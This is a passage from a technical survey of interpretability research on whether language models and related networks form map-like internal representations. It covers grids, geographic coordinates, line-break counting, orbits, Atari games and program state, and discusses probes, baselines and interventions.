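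Arditi then switched off attention heads in Llama. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid visible. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 30% and broke up the grid. Disabling 32 other heads left accuracy at about 85%. The model can therefore predict poorly even when the grid is visible, and the grid depends on previous-token heads, whose copying would produce a grid by itself. But this simple mixing should produce a grid early in the walk, and the real one takes many tokens to appear. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) explains mathematically how the layout could emerge gradually from a general bias toward vectors that vary smoothly across the graph.

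Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and the two layouts appeared in separate principal components. They describe these components as orthogonal, which is true of all principal components and so is not additional evidence. Running Arditi's calculation on a mixed walk would better test whether copying could produce both layouts.

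Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations shifted the model's preference 45% of the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, while adding random directions had almost no effect. It was much harder to shift predictions about particular connections that the prompt had not shown. The model therefore seems to have a usable signal for whether the graph is a grid or a ring, but the evidence that it uses a full map is weaker. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, also found that models struggle to use these layouts for other tasks.

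The notation directly affects the geometry of the representations. In a random walk, adjacent tokens are neighbours on the map, so an ordinary copying mechanism can produce a map-like geometry. In the taxi strings, the token before a turn is usually another turn, so the same mechanism would not place nearby intersections together. An edge list falls in between, because only the tokens within each pair are sure to be neighbours. Park and colleagues used what was effectively an edge list without separators in their ring experiments, replacing the continuous walk with randomly chosen pairs of neighbours, and the ring still appeared.

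### One maze as a list and as a drawing

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave language models the same mazes in two formats and measured only their answers. They wrote the mazes either as edge lists or as grids of characters, with `#` for a wall and `.` for an open square. The table gives the percentage of 50 5×5 mazes that each of four models solved, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

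| Model | List, direct | Drawing, direct | List, with reasoning | Drawing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |

Three of the models did much better with the list, but only when they reasoned in writing. Without reasoning, no model did better with the list, and Gemini did much worse. A model that searches in writing can copy one connection after another from a list. In a drawing, the square below the current one is a row later in the string, so the model has to count characters to find it.

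Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models lack robust spatial world models. Their results show that performance depends on the format, but they did not examine activations, and the taxi study shows that a model can behave poorly even when a map can be read from its activations. Not all models have difficulty with mazes drawn as text. In *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90% of mazes when given a correct text grid, compared with 31% when given images.

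Small changes to a drawing can also affect accuracy. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) asked models which quarter of a grid contained a mark. In the original grids, each dot shared a token with the space after it. Removing the spaces and adding centre lines raised the average accuracy of Anthropic's models to almost 100% and that of OpenAI's to about 80%. Because both changes were made together, the gain can't be attributed to the tokens alone.

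*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) varied the text format used to describe a grid and measured both models' navigation and their activations. Models navigated most successfully when the text gave coordinates. But in Llama-3.1-8B, some units in the middle layers tracked the agent's position in every format, so a format can make a task harder without removing the position from the activations.

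## Geographic coordinates and other continuous quantities

Squares, digits and intersections come in fixed sets, so each can have its own token. Latitude and the position of a planet vary continuously, and no vocabulary has a token for every value. Ordinary text mostly leaves such numbers out and names the place instead. To include the numbers, a researcher can divide the range into bins and give each bin a token. Neither place names nor bin tokens show which values are close together, so the model has to learn this from the data.

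### Latitude and longitude from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the model 39,585 place names one at a time, from cities to lakes and buildings, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. With these activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the true coordinates as the rows of $Y$, their linear probe is the ridge regression

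$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y.$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The table gives $R^2$ on places the probe had not seen. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

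| Model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | New York City, linear | New York City, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe on the world map and slightly lower on New York. The results for time were similar. The two probes scored 0.835 and 0.839 on the largest model when predicting the year a historical figure died.

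Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference to accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it. The dates of news headlines were easier to read at a final period than at the last word. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked place or time. Fixing one time neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

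### A map or a list of countries

These scores don't require the model to have a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that it might only store which country each place is in, along a separate direction for each country. Suppose three of these directions, at right angles and of length 1, stand for France, Kenya and Uruguay. The probe

$$w = 47\, f_{\text{France}} + 0\, f_{\text{Kenya}} - 33\, f_{\text{Uruguay}}$$

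then gives a latitude of 47° for every place in France and −33° for every place in Uruguay. The probe learned those numbers from its training labels. It could equally well have learned the number of letters in each country's name, so its success would reveal nothing about how the model arranges the countries.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well country labels alone predict a place's coordinates. Assigning each place its country's average position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

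Leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data is a better test, because the probe can't learn those countries' coordinates from labels. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They took this result as weak evidence for a map, since features for larger regions could also produce it. For example, a probe that had learned a direction for "Scandinavia" from Sweden and Denmark would also place Norway roughly correctly.

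When Barenholtz left out whole continents when training the probes, every probe on a language model did worse than guessing the average. Within countries, the predictions of the Llama-2-7B probe correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country labels, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were higher, at 0.55 and 0.53, presumably because it no longer had to fit the much larger differences between countries. Llama-2 therefore stores some information about where places are within a country, though the original probe's score mostly reflects which country they are in.

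### What word statistics already contain

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. It doesn't process sentences or take word order into account. Barenholtz ran the same regression on such vectors, averaging the word vectors when a place name had several words. Some vectors came from Wikipedia2Vec, which also learns one vector for each Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. The table shows the results for 5,984 places outside the training set.

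| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

Fixed vectors for places match Pythia on $R^2$, but their median error is twice as large. $R^2$ depends heavily on the worst misses, so it can hide how precisely a model locates a typical place. The comparison also favours the fixed vectors in one respect, because each is already matched to the right place, while a language model has to work out which Paris a name refers to. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding coordinates can't establish that language models have a map, not that they lack one.

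The way a tokenizer splits names explains little of the language models' advantage. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into several tokens, so the last token alone often identifies the place poorly. But averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in a name raised $R^2$ for latitude only from 0.50 to 0.52, while Pythia's later layers reached 0.76 on the same places. Most of the gain must come from the model processing the tokens together.

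Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why counts of neighbouring words should yield coordinates at all. They assume that how often two words appear together depends only on the distance between the things they name:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\, P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, $P_{ij}$ is how often $i$ and $j$ appear together, and $C$ is usually larger for shorter distances. A word embedding compresses the table of these frequencies into its strongest patterns. If only distance matters, those patterns are waves. For a quantity $x$ that runs from −1 to 1 and then starts again, such as the time of year, the vector for each word consists of $\cos \pi x$, $\sin \pi x$, $\cos 2\pi x$, $\sin 2\pi x$ and so on, and the faster waves have smaller amplitudes.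 The first two place the months on a circle.

No single one of these dimensions holds $x$, yet a linear probe can recover it by adding up waves:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

If the values are spread evenly, the first wave gives an $R^2$ of 0.61, the first three give 0.83 and the first five give 0.89. A few dimensions of a curved representation can therefore give a high score, but a map, which has two coordinates, needs more. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound under which halving the squared error takes about twice as many dimensions for one quantity and four times as many for two. Another possible reason for the failure on missing continents is that a sum of waves fitted to one part of a range can be very inaccurate outside it.

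Real text meets the assumption only approximately, but the geometry doesn't depend on exact counts. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" appear more often with winter months than with summer months, which is enough to recover the season. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns in word embeddings and in a language model resembled those the theory predicts from distances on the map. Longitude should form a loop like the months, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports tentative signs of one in a text-embedding model.

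With place names, much of the linear structure already exists in pairwise word counts, whereas in Othello the model has to compute who owns each disc. An untrained network is therefore too weak a baseline for this kind of probe, since it has learned nothing from text.

### Cities without names

A linear map can also form when the text contains no place names. Beckmann and colleagues found one in the taxi model, with an $R^2$ of 0.988 on unseen intersections. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with 5,075 real cities, each named by a random number. Small transformers read strings such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` one character at a time, without ever receiving the cities' coordinates. Other tasks were to give the angle between three cities, the compass direction from one to another, or whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others.

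A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates after training on most of the tasks, though the arrangement of the cities differed by task. The cities formed thin threads after training on distances, a curved sheet after training on angles, and separate clusters after training on compass directions. When one model learned all seven tasks, the map was visible in its first principal components without a probe. The cities were written the same way in every task, so the questions in the training data determined the map's shape and prominence.

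These numbers can't have the associations that place names have in ordinary text. Simple statistics could still help, because each city tends to appear with certain answers. For example, a city in New Zealand is far from most others, so its distances are usually large. Park didn't measure how much of the map could come from such averages.

### Counting characters

Tokens also obscure the physical layout of text. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so predicting the next token requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. Tokens vary in length, and a token's ID doesn't indicate how many characters it contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts these line breaks. In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The word "tin"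 fits, but "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line.

The model first estimates the number of characters since the last line break. Attention heads in the first layer roughly count the tokens since that break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. In files that list changes to code, the symbol `@@` can mark a new starting point, and inserting it into ordinary prose diverted the attention of some of the counting heads and disrupted the line break.

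A linear probe on the residual stream after the second of these layers predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and describing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. Replacing the part of an activation within those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

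### Why a curve can hold a number better than a line

Suppose a model has to store a count from 0 to 7 in a vector of length at most 1. It could space the eight values evenly along a line, around a circle, or along a helix, which goes around the circle while rising.

| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts | $R^2$ of a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Line from −1 to 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
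| Helix of radius 0.9, rising from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.70 | 1 |

Neighboring counts are closer together on the line than on the helix. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every coordinate, choosing the nearest position gives the wrong count about 15% of the time in the middle of the line, but less than 0.1% of the time on the helix. Without noise, a linear regression recovers the count perfectly from both, so its score is the same for both. With 150 counts, a line would have to be very long or its points very close together.

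The second advantage of a curve is that the model can rotate it. To notice that a line is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, and it compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the count $c$ and the width $w$ were single numbers, the product $cw$ would simply grow with both. If they are points on a circle at angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$, the head can turn one of them by a fixed angle $\delta$, and the product becomes

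$$\cos(\theta_c + \delta - \theta_w),$$

which is largest when the count is a fixed distance short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves, each with a different offset. One head alone gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but together they cover the whole range. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in subspaces almost at right angles, so a flat surface can separate words that fit from words that don't.

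The evidence is stronger for rotation than for precision. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count were off by about 5 characters, which is enough to misjudge whether a word fits. Unequal token lengths alone can't explain the curve, because GPT-2's learned position vectors form a similar spiral even though token positions increase in equal steps. The model has to compute the count because tokens differ in length, but the curve's shape probably comes from the need to compare and distinguish many values.

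Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.86 at its best layer. Removing the three main dimensions of the helix made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained the model to bring its helix closer to an ideal one, without training it on where to break a line. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved helix back into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from other changes caused by the training.

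### Planetary orbits in 7,000 bins

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets orbiting stars and made tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion of these tokens, predicted new orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

To find out whether it had also learned Newton's laws, they trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and tested it on others, but its predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted and got a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. This tests how the model adapts, so it doesn't show whether a probe could have read the force from the original activations.

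In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to the bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones until training brings them together. In the token table of the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In the probe's output, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. The model still predicted positions accurately, so it must have kept finer information about them in a form that a linear probe on the token table can't recover.

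Liu and colleagues then varied the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$ in a simpler world, a point moving back and forth in a sine wave. The part of the coordinate that a linear probe could not recover followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Finer bins describe the world more precisely but make its geometry harder to learn. Widening the token vectors beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped. The formula comes from small experiments, and the gains from more data slowed at larger sizes.

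Entering numbers directly, without bins, avoids this problem because the input already contains the map. But Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attributed this to errors that build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Bins limit these errors by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. When Liu and colleagues added a little noise to the input positions during training, the model learned to correct such errors, and continuous coordinates outperformed bins at every amount of data they tried.

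Even with continuous coordinates, the quantities a linear probe could recover depended on how much of the past the model received. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ for the force and for the shape of the elliptical orbit.

| Positions the model can use | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. The Keplerian model made the more accurate long-range predictions.

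The high score for force is less surprising than it looks. For short time steps, the force on a planet is approximately proportional to

$$r_{i+1} - 2r_i + r_{i-1},$$

where $r_i$ is its position at step $i$. A model that receives the last two positions and predicts the next one may hold all three, and a weighted sum of them then gives both components of the force. This doesn't explain the equally good result for the force's overall strength, which is not a weighted sum of positions.

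The reply also used an easier world, in which all planets orbit a star of the same mass, so two positions are enough to predict the next. In the original data the masses vary, so a model would need a longer history to infer them. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the test of adapting to new tasks, and a model from which the force can be linearly decoded might still fail it.

### Atari games as tokens and as frames

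*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compares two networks that predict the next frame of a video game. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, then predicts the tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND works on the continuous pixel values and gradually turns noise into the next frame. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The table gives the $R^2$ of probes at the best layer for each property.

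| Property in Breakout | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Linear probes nearly match nonlinear ones, and the two networks' results are almost the same despite their different inputs. In Pong, a simpler game, the linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 and 0.98. The paddle and the game score are uninformative tests of the networks because a linear probe on the raw pixels recovers both almost perfectly. The raw-pixel probe fails on the ball, with an $R^2$ of −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position.

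In IRIS, most of the linear structure comes from the tokenizer, before any sequence prediction takes place. The network that turns frames into tokens already gives an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Unlike the bins for planets, these tokens come from a network that learned to compress images.

Choosing the best layer also hides a large difference inside DIAMOND. In Breakout, a linear probe for the ball's position in one of the later layers scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so the position was present there but not linearly decodable. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95. The difference between the games may arise because connections that carry raw image detail past the middle of the network mix it with the position, and Breakout has more detail.

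Zhang also shifted activations in IRIS along the probe directions, and larger shifts changed the predictions more. Larger shifts in a random direction would probably do the same, and Zhang didn't check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. The comparison between the two networks also doesn't isolate the effect of serialization, because they differ in architecture and training as well as input. Both networks receive frames that show the ball's position, but no single frame shows its speed, so a probe for speed would show what each network computes from the sequence.

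## Program state

Source code describes how to change a state but usually leaves out the state itself. An execution trace adds it by printing every variable after each line. Here is a four-line program in both forms:

| Bare code | Execution trace | What a reader of the bare code must compute |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 2` | `a = 2 {a: 2}` | nothing |
| `b = 3` | `b = 3 {a: 2, b: 3}` | nothing |
| `a = a + b` | `a = a + b {a: 5, b: 3}` | 2 + 3 |
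| `b = a - b` | `b = a - b {a: 5, b: 2}` | 5 − 3, where the 5 is itself a result |

The bare code doesn't contain the number 5, so a model can only get the value of `a` by computing it. In the trace, the model can copy the value from the last state. A model that writes the trace still has to compute each new value once, but it can always start from the previous state.

The notation also affects how much tracking the program state improves a model's predictions. After the fourth line of bare code, almost any line could come next, and the value of `a` rarely influences which one a programmer writes. In a trace, a model that doesn't keep track of `a` will soon predict a wrong token.

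### A robot whose path the text never shows

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses bare code in which the next line does depend on the state. The programs are in Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. The programs have no loops or conditions.

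Each training text begins with five pairs of 8×8 grids, written with one token per square. Then comes a program of 6 to 10 operations that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The text never shows the intermediate grids. But the rest of the program has to take the robot in each grid from its current square to its final one, so a model that tracks the robots can predict the next operation better. After training on 500,000 programs, a transformer with 350 million parameters wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

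Jin and Rinard averaged the model's activations over all layers and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot: the direction it faces, its position relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for one with two. The table shows the percentages for each fact after one operation and after five.

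| Property | Linear, after 1 | Two hidden layers, after 1 | Linear, after 5 | Two hidden layers, after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 46.7 | 89.1 | 51.5 | 87.1 |
| Position | 85.0 | 93.3 | 60.1 | 74.9 |
| Obstacle ahead | 73.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

Direction is the easiest of the three to compute, since it depends only on the starting direction and the turns, but it shows by far the largest gap between the probes. The labels may be part of the reason. The five robots start in different directions but always make the same turns, so a model could store the net turn once and the starting directions separately. A robot that faces east may have started north and turned right, or started south and turned left. A linear probe can't combine the starting direction with the net turn, for the same reason it can't read a disc's colour in Othello. Labelling direction relative to the start,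 as Jin and Rinard did for position, would test this explanation.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. If the five operations are equally common, three in five first operations leave the direction unchanged, so a probe that could read only the starting direction would score about 60%. Averaging the layers may also have hidden a direction that was linearly decodable at a single layer.

The task is also slightly harder because the probes read the activations from which the model chooses an operation, while the labels describe the robot after that operation. When the labels instead described the state the robot had already reached, the linear probe scored 64.4% and the deepest probe 85.6%.

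### Whether the probe runs the program

A probe with two hidden layers might compute the robot's state itself, using activations that contain only the starting grids and the operations so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the operations mean. In one version, left and right turns swap meanings. In another, all five operations change, so that, for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They reran every program under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the activations held only a record of the program, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the original ones.

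| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All operations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the real state. But when all the operations change, four of the five turn the robot, up from two, which makes its direction harder to work out from any record. Swapping left and right avoids that problem, but the prompt still contains the final grids, which help to predict the robot's state only under the real rules.

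In another experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones, gave the model the original programs, and probed for the state already reached. The advantage of the real rules over the swapped ones fell from 4.5 points to 0.7 for the linear probe and from 1.7 to 0.1 for the deepest probe. They note that a swapped path is often a mirror image of the real one, so a probe can easily convert between them, and that the model had never trained on prompts like these. The real rules kept their advantage over the fully changed ones, at 9.1 points for the linear probe and 4.8 for the deepest.

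The evidence therefore favours the view that the model represents the robot's state, but it is weaker for the deeper probes. The deepest probe reached 76.1% accuracy under rules the model never learned, so much of its 82.3% accuracy under the original rules may come from the probe itself. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the activations, so they didn't test whether the model uses the robot's state to choose operations.

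### Where a text keeps an object's state

A story or a set of instructions can change the state of objects, much as a program changes the state of variables. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied Alchemy, a dataset in which each text lists the amount and colour of liquid in several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. The models they used, BART and T5, have encoders that don't mask later tokens, so an instruction at the end of the text can change the vectors at the beginning.

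A linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the encoder's vectors, averaged over the words that first describe the beaker. It was right for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. Assuming that nothing had changed would be right for 62.7%, and the probe reached 64.9% on a network with random weights. It got every beaker in a text right for only 7.6% of texts with BART and 14.3% with T5.

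The best single token for reading a beaker's contents was the word for its original colour, even when the colour had since changed. Tokens that described a different beaker did barely better than always guessing the most common contents. The opening list gives each beaker its own place in the string, and the encoder seems to update the contents there.

An intervention showed that the models use these vectors. The researchers took two texts with the same opening list. One text then empties the first beaker, and the other empties the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. A model that treats both beakers as empty after this change should avoid instructions that use either. For T5, 75.4% of the next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts.

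In the other dataset, TextWorld, a player explores rooms and handles objects such as keys and chests. Probes did best at the last mention of an object, but the location mattered much less here. Reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only a few points. TextWorld has no fixed list with a place for each object, which may be why the information is more spread out.

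A model that masks later tokens can't store a beaker's final contents at the tokens of the opening list, because those tokens can't draw on the instructions that follow. It has to store the updated state at a later token or work it out when a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared these possibilities on texts in which objects move between boxes, each ending with a question about one box. Probes at the last token could not recover the contents of all the boxes, which the study takes as evidence that models gather information about a box only once the question names it. But these probes could also miss the contents of other boxes if a model had kept them up to date at earlier tokens.

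Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a related pattern in the same kind of task. Their linear probes identified a box's original contents with 0.54 to 0.87 accuracy, but its current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29 accuracy.

### Variable values in code models

Ravulapalli and Chadha also probed for the values of variables in Python. When the model answered wrongly on synthetic programs, a probe often still recovered the correct value, at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of guessing. But the probe never outperformed the model's own output scores, so those scores may already have contained the correct answer even though the model ranked another value first.

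With real Python functions, the probe did about as well as choosing at random among the values visible in the prompt. Such a baseline matters because a probe can seem to track a variable when it has only found a number in the prompt. In the four-line program above, for example, `b` ends as 2, which is also the number in the first line. On another set of real programs, decoding the activations where the model gives its answer recovered the program's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha treat these results as inconclusive, partly because the models made too few mistakes on that set to study.

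*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) probes for a variable's role instead, such as whether it accumulates a total or keeps the best value so far. A model may recognise a role from the form of the code without computing any values, so a successful probe is not evidence that the model tracks program state.

The most direct comparison of two notations for the same computation comes from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They wrote short Python programs once with a loop and once with every repetition spelled out:

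```
x = 1                      x = 1
for i in range(3):         x = x + 2
    x = x + 2              x = x + 2
                           x = x + 2
```

The answer was always a single digit. At every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the activation at the prompt's last token. To test whether the model itself could use that activation, they copied it into a prompt that contained only the question, not the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

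The linear probe first found the answer at about the same layer for the loop and the spelled-out version, so a linear probe alone would not have shown the effect of the notation. In later layers, the activation reached a form that the model could use without the program more often with the loop than with the spelled-out version. Across all the kinds of program tested, this form appeared an average of 10.7 layers after the probe first found the answer, or about 38% of the model's depth.

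The first layer at which a probe is correct is an unreliable measure, because the probe can be correct by chance. With ten possible digits and 28 layers, independent random guesses would be right at least once about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, requiring the probe to be correct at two or three layers in a row, and their main findings held.

In programs with two interacting variables, the advantage of loops was traced to MLPs near the end of the network. Copying the outputs of two of these MLPs from the loop version into the spelled-out version closed 82.6% of the gap in the score for the correct answer, but it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying an MLP output from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none.

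### Programs that only rearrange

The Python line `a, b, c = b, a, c` swaps the values of `a` and `b` and leaves `c` unchanged. Many other problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, can be rewritten as sequences of such permutations on five objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the current permutation after every token in sequences of up to 100.

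Each token is a permutation. For example, 231 moves the object in first place to second, the one in second to third, and the one in third to first. The parity of an order is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach it from the starting order.

| Token | Order after it | Parity | Position of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A B C | even | 3 |
| 213 | B A C | odd | 3 |
| 132 | B C A | even | 2 |
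| 213 | C B A | odd | 1 |
| 231 | A C B | odd | 2 |

Working from left to right, as in the table, would take a transformer one layer per token. Instead, some models combine neighbouring tokens. Here, the first two tokens together amount to 312 and the last two to 321, and applying 312 and then 321 gives 132, which is the order A C B. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the associative algorithm. After layer $\ell$, the vector at token $t$ combines the last $2^\ell$ permutations:

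$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t.$$

Seven layers are then enough for 100 tokens. Until a vector covers the whole sequence, it describes the effect of a recent stretch of tokens rather than the current order. Each added layer should therefore about double the sequence length at which a linear probe can recover the order, and the probe's accuracy did rise roughly exponentially with depth.

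Other models use a method called the parity-associative algorithm. In the first few layers, some attention heads attend mostly to tokens with odd parity, which lets the model compute the parity of the whole sequence. With three objects, the parity rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then combines neighbouring tokens to find the correct order among those that remain. At around the second layer, a linear probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if the activations there encoded only the parity.

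Both kinds of model predict the order, and the order determines parity. Yet linear probes could recover parity from the early layers of the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer of the associative models, or not at all. This could happen if the six orders lay on a circle, like the days of the week, with even and odd orders alternating. A linear probe could still identify each order, but no straight line would separate the even orders from the odd ones.

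In parity-associative models with three objects, the six orders form a triangular prism. Parity determines which end of the prism an order is on, and each of the three long edges joins one even and one odd order. The pairs differ between models. In one example from the paper, both orders in each pair have C in the same position. Parity and the position of C together identify the order, and a model can update each separately using only the next token.

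The notation was the same throughout, so it didn't determine what was linearly decodable. Even changing the order of the training examples could lead a model to the other algorithm. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one when started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. Models that started from random weights and first trained on documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together always learned the associative algorithm. Preliminary training on random permutations had no effect. Models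 that used the associative algorithm generally performed better on longer sequences.

### Copying the state from a trace

*CWM* (2025) describes a language model trained on traces of real Python programs that pair each executed line with a snapshot of the variables. The snapshots are shorter than those in the table at the start of this section because two dots replace any value that has not changed. The last state of the four-line program would be `{a: .., b: 2}`, so a model would have to get the value of `a` from earlier in the trace.

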